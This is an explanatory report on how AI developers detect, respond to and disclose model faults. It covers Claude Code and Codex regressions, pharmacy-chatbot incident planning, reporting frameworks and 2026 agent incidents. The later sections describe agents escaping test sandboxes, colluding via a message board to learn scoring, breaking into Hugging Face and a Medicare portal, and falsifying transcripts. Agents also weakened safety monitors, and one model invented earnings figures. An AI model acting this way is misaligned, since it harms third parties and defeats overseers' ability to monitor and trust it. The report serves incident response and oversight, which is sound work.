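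The company had reason to be cautious, because some of the users' evidence was poor. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*, a benchmark group called BridgeMind announced on 12 April that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83% to 68%. An outside researcher pointed out that the earlier test had six tasks and the later one thirty. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Anthropic had by then undone the first two changes and had not yet made the third, so even the smaller drop was probably chance.

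Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, made a more careful complaint. On 2 April, she published an analysis of 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and argued that since February the model had been reasoning less and had become quicker to edit code without studying it first. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning in February, but that this didn't affect the reasoning itself. Saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that it hadn't happened. He also defended the lower setting as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic abandoned it on 7 April.

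Laurenzo seems to have correctly noticed a problem but partly misidentified it. She dated the decline to February, before any of the changes that Anthropic later identified, but according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms she described closely match the effects of those changes. Few customers could have done what she did. Most can say only that the product feels worse, so the developer has to work out whether they are right.

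Users also have to be present to notice faults. InfoQ quotes a customer who said that someone working alongside Claude Code can see a drop in quality and correct it, while in an automated process the errors stay hidden until several tasks later. Developers who rely on complaints may therefore hear about faults later as customers leave more work to unattended agents.

### What monitoring would have had to measure

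The developer could have detected each of these faults by measurement. The last column of the table gives a plausible measurement for each.

| Fault | Began | Undone | How the developer learned of it | A measurement that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began after 4 days | User feedback and internal signals | How often the old and new versions approve of a bad idea |
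| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | After 30 days | User complaints | Share of short requests reaching the servers for long texts |
| Claude: stray text | 25 August 2025 | After 8 days | Investigation of complaints | Share of English conversations with answers containing other scripts |
| Claude: wrong candidate words | About 25 August 2025 | After 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | Investigation of complaints, then further reports | Differences between the shortcut and an exact calculation |
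| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | After 34 days | User complaints | Which setting people prefer after trying both |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | After 15 days | User complaints | Amount of earlier reasoning kept in resumed sessions |
| Claude Code: short replies | 16 April 2026 | After 4 days | Broader tests during the investigation | Scores on a wide range of coding tasks, with and without the instruction |

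Few of these measurements require anyone to read a customer's conversation. Several are simple counts, which can detect rare faults far better than a test of quality can. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 70% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 1.6 points, and the test needs about 2,500 questions for that drop to be twice the usual chance variation. If 0.8% are misrouted, the score falls by 0.08 points, and the test needs about a million questions. An engineer who counted short requests on the long-text servers could have seen the fault on its first day.

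A larger trial of ChatGPT would not have helped, because OpenAI had asked users which answers they preferred, and more data would have measured those preferences more precisely without showing whether the model was sycophantic. OpenAI needed a test in which a user proposes something foolish, such as quitting a job in a rage, and the model should object. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

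All these measurements are easy to suggest in hindsight, but a developer would have had to choose them in advance from thousands of others, most of which would never reveal a fault. Some are general enough to be worth making anyway. For example, comparing the output of each type of server with a trusted calculation could reveal many different faults, including ones nobody has imagined.

### Whether the promised repairs would have helped

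After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests, continuous testing of the systems that serve customers, and better tools for tracing complaints without giving up privacy. If it made these changes, they don't seem to have prevented the trouble with Claude Code six months later.

The new tests may still have worked as intended. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that its servers and the interface through which other companies use its models were working properly. The faults were in Claude Code, the program built around the model, so a test that sent questions straight to the model would have missed them.

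Continuous tests run through Claude Code itself would have been more useful, but probably not enough. For the lower reasoning setting, they would have shown only what Anthropic already knew and had accepted. A test would have caught the lost reasoning only if it had started a task, waited more than an hour and then continued, which few automated tests do. The shorter replies had already passed several weeks of testing because the tests were too narrow.

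Better tools for tracing complaints may have helped most. Anthropic says it could identify and fix the problems because people sent feedback through Claude Code or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

Anthropic's promises in April 2026 matched the new faults more closely. It said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, that it would run a broad set of tests on every change to the model's instructions, and that it would release risky changes gradually. A gradual release could well have exposed the lost reasoning if somebody had compared resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones. Each set of promises seems well designed for the faults that prompted it, but that gives little assurance about other kinds of fault.

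### Complaints about Codex

OpenAI has had the same trouble as Anthropic. After it released a new model for its coding assistant Codex on 15 September 2025, more and more users said publicly that Codex was performing badly. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team had "no immediate evidence" of this from its own usage or its main product figures. The team investigated anyway and assigned some of its best engineers to the question full time.

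They first improved the feedback command so that each complaint was linked to the hardware that had handled the conversation. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also switched every employee to the version that customers used, a step Anthropic promised to take in part six months later. Finally, they looked for a relationship between the hardware serving a request and whether users came back, a way to detect dissatisfaction without waiting for complaints.

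The team found several small faults rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. Codex also lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. A bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions had sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The company's overall figures were too coarse to reveal problems this small, but the complaints gave engineers particular conversations to examine.

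The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes tracing it himself. From 1 October 2025, a security measure in Codex deleted settings that tell other programs where to find the software libraries they need. The programs didn't crash, but on some computers they fell back on much slower methods. One calculation in Fitch's tests took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The deletion happened before Codex started logging, so its logs didn't record it.

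Fitch reported the fault on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a repair the next day. The fault had lasted more than three months. His page also advertises his skills, so he may overstate how much the fault mattered, but OpenAI thanked him in its release notes. Users with unusual set-ups were better placed to find this fault than OpenAI was, because the damage occurred on their computers.

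### Successes that leave no record

Users generally seem to have noticed the faults first in these cases, but the cases are a biased sample. A company has a strong reason to publish a detailed account when thousands of customers are complaining, and much less reason when a monitor catches a fault in a trial release and an engineer reverses the change within the hour.

The bias could be large. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 100 faults in a year and its monitors find 90 of them before users do. If it publishes accounts of half the faults that users found first and one in a hundred of the others, it will publish about six accounts. Users will have noticed first in five of them, although they noticed first in only one in ten of all the faults. A collection of postmortems therefore can't establish how often monitoring fails. The cases do show that monitoring can fail for weeks at companies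 with skilled engineers and a great deal of data.

Short public notices can leave it unclear who noticed a problem first. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on the company's status page on 27 October, at first said only that the company was investigating a potential problem with one of its models. It gave no cause and didn't say who had noticed the problem, so either monitoring or a customer complaint could have prompted the notice.

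Other faults are missing from the published cases because neither the developer nor its users noticed them. The dosage error could be one of these. The Claude Code and Codex cases depend on programmers, who are demanding customers and see at once when code fails to run. Parents asking about medicines are less able to tell when an answer is wrong, so the published cases may make users in general look more observant than they are.

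The 115 alerts in Ranganathan and colleagues' study count as successes for monitoring because each came before any customer's report, but most concerned servers that had stopped working properly. Cases where monitoring caught bad answers first are harder to find. Sheahan's search of ChatGPT conversations, for example, relied on users who were visibly upset, even if they hadn't filed a complaint.

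In another case, OpenAI needed both user complaints and its own records to find a problem. Its article *Where the goblins came from* recounts that after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff therefore looked into its verbal habits and saw that it was mentioning goblins more often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, use of the word had risen by 175%. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. This imbalance pointed to a mistake in how OpenAI had trained that personality, which no single user could have worked out.

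OpenAI's replays of old conversations come closer to finding faults before users do. A replay before release could have revealed GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking", which few users would have recognised. However, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* studied GPT-5.1 and two other earlier releases in retrospect, and made predictions in advance only for GPT-5.4. Before releasing a later model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents and found that the new model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories checked.

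The clearest success with a running system also comes from inside OpenAI. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that a monitor of the company's own coding agents flagged every incident that employees had reported and others that they had missed. OpenAI could make this comparison because it had a record of what the monitor and its staff had each caught. Microsoft's tickets likewise show whether a person or a monitor reported each fault. Other developers could publish how many faults people and monitors each reported in their own products without revealing anything about a customer, preferably counting wrong answers separately from outages.

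## From detection to incident report

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's developer released its update on 1 June. On 10 June, a pharmacist reported that the chatbot had recommended an adult's dose for a four-year-old. By the next evening, staff had searched the logs and found about 220 similar answers, all given since the update. The developer now has a confirmed malfunction and needs to stop the harm before it fully understands the cause.

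*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the response to a dangerous AI failure into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. It adapts these stages from NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of the steps also suit failures such as a wrong dose. The plan assumes that the developer controls access to the model, so it doesn't cover models that anyone can download.

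### Preparation

Much of the response depends on what the developer decided before June. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written plan that names the failures to watch for, the evidence that should trigger action and the people who may take it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts giving irrelevant answers at one in the morning. Software cuts off most customers once the share of answers rated unsatisfactory passes 3%. A team leader then shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep, because the plan allows it. (A 3% limit would never catch the dosage error, which affects one answer in 10,000 and leaves most parents satisfied.)

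The pharmacy chain needs a plan too, since switching off the chatbot could leave parents with nobody to ask. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree in advance on a substitute, such as an older model, simpler software or human staff, and to write it into the contract along with the developer's right to restrict the model. They also advise including exceptions in any guarantee of continuous service, because an unconditional guarantee could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon.

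### Saving the logs and judging severity

In the second stage, staff check whether an alert reflects a real fault. A burst of strange prompts, for example, might come from an authorised security test. Once they confirm a fault, they should preserve the evidence. A developer that normally erases conversations after a few weeks has to exempt the relevant ones.

Sidhu and colleagues list the records an investigator needs, including the inputs and outputs, the model version, its settings, and a dated history of changes to the model, its safeguards and the tools it can use. They want developers to store these records so that any tampering is detectable, which matters when the company under investigation also holds the evidence.

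Severity depends on how many people the fault affected, how long it lasted and how badly it could hurt them. Here the developer knows of 220 answers over eleven days. If a pharmacist reads them and judges that thirty could put a child in hospital, the case should go at once to someone with the authority to withdraw the update.

### Limiting or withdrawing the system

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction, some much more useful against malfunctions than others. Blocking particular users can stop a prankster, but it wouldn't prevent the dosage error, which any parent might encounter. Limiting how many questions people can ask would reduce correct doses in the same proportion as wrong ones. The developer could restrict a capability, by filtering out answers that give a dose for a child, or forbid a use, by blocking all questions about children's medicines. It could also shut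 down the whole system.

When an update has caused the fault, going back to the previous version is often the simplest fix. But if the June update also fixed the leaking prompt, going back would bring the leak back. A filter on children's doses might then be the better temporary measure.

Shutting down a model is the most expensive choice. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to shut down a model once customers have built products on it, particularly if those customers might move to a less cautious competitor.

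Withdrawing the update on 12 June prevents new wrong answers, but some parents may still have the old ones on their phones, so the developer has to warn them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting customers with safety-critical uses first, and reaching individual subscribers by email or public announcement. The pharmacy chain would come first here, and it may be the only company that knows who the parents are. The warning has to say which advice to discard, because a notice that the company has "improved accuracy" would not help a parent who is about to give a second dose.

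### Finding the cause and checking the repair

The developer still needs to know why the update produced wrong doses, or a later update may bring them back. Suppose engineers find in the change log that the June version rereads less of each conversation. The model may miss a child's age if the parent mentioned it several messages earlier. The engineers can test this by repeating the failed conversations with the age moved into the last message. If the errors disappear, the explanation is probably right.

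O'Brien and colleagues also want the review to establish why earlier checks missed the fault. In this case, the test questions might all have given the age and asked about the dose in a single message.

Knowing the cause makes the repair much easier to verify. With randomly chosen medical questions, the developer would need about 30,000, as it did before release, for a 95% chance of exposing the error if it were still there. But if all the errors occur in the 1% of questions where the parent gave the age earlier, the error rate among those questions is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, and about 300 of them would be enough. The developer should also test other subjects, since a repair can cause new faults.

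### What the report contains

The developer may also have to report to an authority, sometimes within a legal deadline. Three organisations have proposed what such reports should contain. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposal, which has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The OECD chose these from 88 candidates in four existing schemes for classifying AI systems, recording incidents and recalling products. It kept the criteria that appeared in at least three of the schemes, plus some that added essential detail.

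CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that reports cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. The European Commission has published draft templates for reports under the EU's AI Act. Sidhu and colleagues compared all three approaches, and the table applies their comparison to the dosage error.

| Information | How the approaches differ | What the logs add | What the developer could say without logs |
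|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | All ask for a timeline; the Commission separates start, detection and end | First wrong answer, 1 June | Some time before the first complaint |
| Detection date | As above | Little | 10 June, from the pharmacist's email |
| System and version | The Commission wants product and software identifiers; CSET wants technical documents; the OECD stresses how people were using the system | The version behind each wrong answer | The version now running |
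| Sequence of events | CSET asks for the circumstances; the OECD asks whether several systems interacted | The age given early, then the wrong dose | Whatever the pharmacist saw |
| People affected | The Commission concentrates on users; the OECD includes other groups, such as children; CSET also asks how often the harm occurs | About 220 conversations | One child |
| Suspected cause | The Commission accepts a likely cause at first; the OECD and CSET ask for more detail from the outset | A link to the update, and conversations to test | A guess |

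With logs, the developer can report about 220 bad answers since 1 June instead of a single one on 10 June, and a regulator would probably respond very differently. The developer can give the start date, the version behind each answer, the full sequence and the number of conversations only if it was already keeping records before it knew about the fault.

The number of children who swallowed a wrong dose still has to come from outside the logs. A form that asks only about users could miss those children, because the users were their parents. Sidhu and colleagues' template counts users and non-users separately, and lets the reporter mark a figure as known, estimated or unknown.

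The Commission doesn't define the "end date", so the developer might report 12 June, when it withdrew the update, even though a parent could still follow a saved answer in August.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Someone also has to decide who receives reports and what happens to them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine US industries, from aviation to pesticides, and identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system.

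| Choice | Options | The dosage error as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Teach other developers about the fault, or penalise this one |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | The developer, the chain or the pharmacist could report |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety; the leaking prompt would be security |
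| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | The faulty update; parents using it; a pharmacist stopping a sale; a poisoned child |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether the developer may stay silent |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether an engineer can report without giving a name |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A warning to other developers, or an inspection of this one |

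The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. An engineer is less likely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine her employer, so learning and accountability are hard to combine. Wei and Heim find that few systems manage both, and they suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Anonymity involves a similar conflict because it protects the engineer but can make it impossible to ask her follow-up questions.

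Reports also need to come from several places. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% had told the manufacturer, and only 10% had told a government agency. So the pharmacy chain will probably hear from parents before the model's developer does, and a regulator may hear from very few of them.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

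A chatbot that recommends too much medicine for a child has failed in the same way whether a pharmacist stops the parent from buying it or the child is poisoned. Supporters of near-miss reporting argue that waiting for an injury wastes the warning. Near misses are also far more common than harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. CSET's proposals would require reporting of both near misses and incidents.

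The main objection is the workload. At twenty wrong doses a day, this one fault would generate 7,300 reports a year if the developer had to report each answer separately. Officials who had to read them all could miss something worse. Near misses are also hard to define. A wrong dose that a parent ignored might count, but so might every harmful answer that a filter blocked.

Liability is another concern, because a near-miss report is written evidence that a company knew about a danger, and a lawyer could use it if a child is later hurt. Wei and Heim find wide agreement that people should not be punished for near misses they report themselves, and most near-miss systems are voluntary.

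Reporting each fault once, with a count of the failures, would remove much of the workload, but developers would still have an incentive not to look for faults. A developer that checks thousands of answers will find many near misses, while one that keeps no logs can truthfully report none. Wei and Heim note that some firms deliberately keep fewer records because they fear litigation. A duty to report near misses could therefore make monitoring worse unless developers were also required to monitor or given some protection for what they found.

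### Mandatory, voluntary or both?

The case for mandatory reporting is that companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet. CSET found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. By contrast, according to one analysis, 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug and device regulator's database, come from device manufacturers complying with a legal duty. Mandatory reporting may also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

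Supporters of voluntary reporting usually point to aviation. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. Such protection matters in medicine too. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

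The same model failed on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 US companies joined NASA's scheme and some of those later left. AI may be closer to rail than to aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and that the industry has almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other schemes.

Mandatory reporting has its own failures, especially where the rules are vague. Car makers under US safety investigation denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the faults it had disputed. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, so companies didn't report them even when the thief had also taken the key. An AI developer could similarly argue that a wrong dose was an expected error and therefore not an incident.

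CSET recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, and having an independent agency investigate serious cases. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal hub that would encourage reports by keeping them confidential. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), several other US organisations also support a national database.

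The evidence better supports combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, because mandatory systems mostly collect reports of serious harm and voluntary ones can collect the warnings that come before it. For serious cases, Wei and Heim suggest a short early report that the company can amend as it investigates. The developer could then report the wrong doses on 12 June and explain the lost ages later. However, Wei and Heim did not weigh the full costs and benefits, and a badly coordinated combination can be a burden. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies together have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

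### Whether known incidents reach company filings

Companies listed on US stock markets report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that protects investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often AI incidents appear in these reports. They took incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special-event filings from the twelve months after each incident.

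The researchers could identify only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in the filings. For three more, the filings mentioned a related legal matter without clearly identifying the incident. A second person classified all three differently, so seven is best read as an upper limit. For 278 others, the company discussed the general kind of technology or harm involved, but only 84 of these passages matched both. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents and found no missed disclosures.

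Companies use filings to tell investors what could affect the value of their shares. A company has to judge whether a reasonable investor would consider an event important, which depends on its probability and likely size. The incidents that appeared mostly had large costs or legal consequences. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its algorithmic home-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving unit, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI could be identified in filings. The dosage error would belong in that group, and a multinational might reasonably consider it too small to mention to shareholders even if it had injured several children.

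The study shows that regulators can't rely on financial filings to learn about AI failures. It doesn't show that companies broke the law or concealed anything. All 307 incidents were already public, most came from a few large technology companies, and the sample left out private companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the SEC define which AI incidents matter to investors, and suggests including errors that require widespread remedies for customers. That would bring more incidents into the filings, but other developers need to know which prompts fail, a detail that investors don't need.

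### How one developer's report becomes another's test

Another company's chatbot may also lose track of a child's age. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers share findings that could apply elsewhere, perhaps through an industry body like those companies use to exchange information about cyberattacks. In their hypothetical case, the developer discovers that the model gave irrelevant answers because it was hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power. The developer tells its competitors and asks them to help pay for a test for this behaviour.

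Competitors may need outside pressure to cooperate, and a regulator could supply it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency of incidents, and that the agency then help to amend the developers' safety procedures.

A useful report of the dosage error would state that the model gives adult doses when a parent has mentioned the child's age several messages earlier. A second developer could write 300 conversations of that kind, run them on its own chatbot and add them to its daily tests. It could also search its logs for real conversations that follow the same pattern, and might find the fault before any parent or pharmacist complained. The report could leave out the first developer's name and everything about the families. But if it recorded only "incorrect medical advice", and not where in the conversation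 the age appeared, the second developer would not know what to test.

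## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed

An AI agent can cause harm directly because it runs commands, logs in to services and moves files, whereas the pharmacy chatbot can hurt a child only if somebody follows its advice. The first person an agent harms may never have used it. A parent who gets a wrong answer knows whose chatbot gave it, but the owner of a server that an agent has broken into sees only an intruder and has no reason to look for an AI developer's reporting form.

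Agents can cause problems in places where almost nobody is around to report them. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Gizmodo recounts that two anonymous sources had told Reuters the company learned of it weeks earlier.

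Two other cases have much fuller records, and in both the agents broke into somebody else's computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sealed environments with no internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

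Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages on an internal server meant for downloading software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

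OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

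The agents' heavy use then crashed the server. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told the software's maker about the vulnerability. When OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board, although responders had come across it eight days before the second alert.

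Within a day, agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using flaws in the company's systems and login credentials that people had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 parts of the system that serves the company's datasets, and they downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew an autonomous agent was responsible but, according to the security software company ElcomSoft, could not say whose agent it was or what model it ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data.

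On 19 July, a monitor at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which turned out to be agents attacking OpenAI's own servers. During the investigation, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

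The victim noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, but couldn't use OpenAI's reporting channel because it didn't know OpenAI was involved. OpenAI's monitor raised its alert about a different attack. The companies worked out what had happened only by comparing their findings, which supports the weaker claim that monitoring and outside reports are both needed. The incident also suggests that a developer should check its own agents' records whenever somebody announces an attack by an unidentified agent.

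### Alerts that did not stop the test

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company improved its methods for finding this behaviour after it knew what had happened. METR did not check the claim because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs.

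Paging staff earlier might not have been enough, since they had investigated an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research, but that seems reasonable when the agents were chosen for their ability to break into computers.

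OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its agents had focused on coding work rather than research tests such as ExploitGym, and even an accurate monitor can't detect problems in activity it doesn't cover.

Agents may also tamper with the evidence of what they did. METR found that agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and the two statements may refer to different records.

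OpenAI has also reported cases in which agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a single monitor, especially one that the agent can alter. If two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of those actions will get past both. But if an agent can disable both monitors with the same stolen password, the second adds no protection. To reduce that risk, one monitor could read the agent's reasoning while another, with separate credentials, records network traffic from outside the agent's environment.

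OpenAI's report likewise recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on each other. Its customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that such monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Reports from victims are a further check, because if an agent had falsified OpenAI's logs, that would not have changed Hugging Face's.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered the break-in only later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

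Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI and the government both say there is no evidence that the agent reached personal records.

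Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, seems to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it after the Hugging Face incident by searching the records of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It could do this because it had kept records of a run that nobody had reason to suspect. The search came too late to stop the agent, but without it Services Australia might never have learned of the breach or repaired the weakness.

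OpenAI then waited about four weeks to tell Services Australia. On 10 September it emailed the agency's public address for reporting security weaknesses. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message the following afternoon. They began checking whether the vulnerability existed after the weekend and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, adds that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

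OpenAI probably lengthened the delay by emailing the agency's inbox for vulnerability reports, where staff began by checking whether the weakness was real. OpenAI's agent had already used the weakness to get in. A developer in that position should call the agency's security team or the national cybersecurity authority and begin by saying that a break-in has occurred.

OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. It has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian prime minister said it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

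### Separating the two delays

News reports often gave the Medicare delay as 84 days, counting from the breach on 18 June (universal time) to the email of 10 September. This figure includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it then took to tell the agency. The table shows the two periods separately, using universal time for Hugging Face and Australian time for Medicare.

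| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI knew its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| **Delay in detection** | **9 days** | **Up to 54 days** |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Authorities | OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office | Services Australia told the national signals agency on 15 September |
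| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
| **Delay in telling the victim** | **Same day** | **At least 29 days** |
| **Delay in telling the public** | **1 day** | **At least 43 days** |

Better monitoring could have shortened the 54-day delay in detection, but not the 29 days OpenAI then took to write to Services Australia. A rule requiring a report within a few days of discovery could have shortened those 29 days, but it wouldn't have sped up detection, because the deadline starts only when the developer knows about the incident.

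The nine-day figure for Hugging Face also depends on what counts as knowing. One OpenAI team noticed the late-May activity almost at once, but the company took nine days to connect the break-in itself with its agents. A single discovery date doesn't show that the people who saw the early signs and the people who could have acted on them were in different parts of the company.

### OpenAI's published cases

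On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the disclosure policy it had promised after the wiki episode, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. A model is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the cases and the procedure. In one case, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. In another, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.

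Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is twelve business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, as complex cases involving other organisations generally will, disclosure takes longer.

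OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

The targets are quick, but they apply to the easiest cases. The Medicare breach involved a government agency, so it would probably have gone on the slowest track. Waiting to tell the public may be justified when publication would expose a weakness that the victim hasn't repaired, but that doesn't justify waiting to tell the victim.

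*Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026), published on 6 October, reports that the chief executive said none of the incidents still to be disclosed was as severe as those already public. Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed four more. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

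The number of published cases is a poor measure of how well OpenAI monitors its agents. An automated monitor, an employee, an outside researcher or a later search of old records could have found any of them. As with near misses, a company that looks harder will have more to publish. If OpenAI published when each case began, when staff learned of it and what alerted them, readers could calculate the time to detection and see which methods were working.

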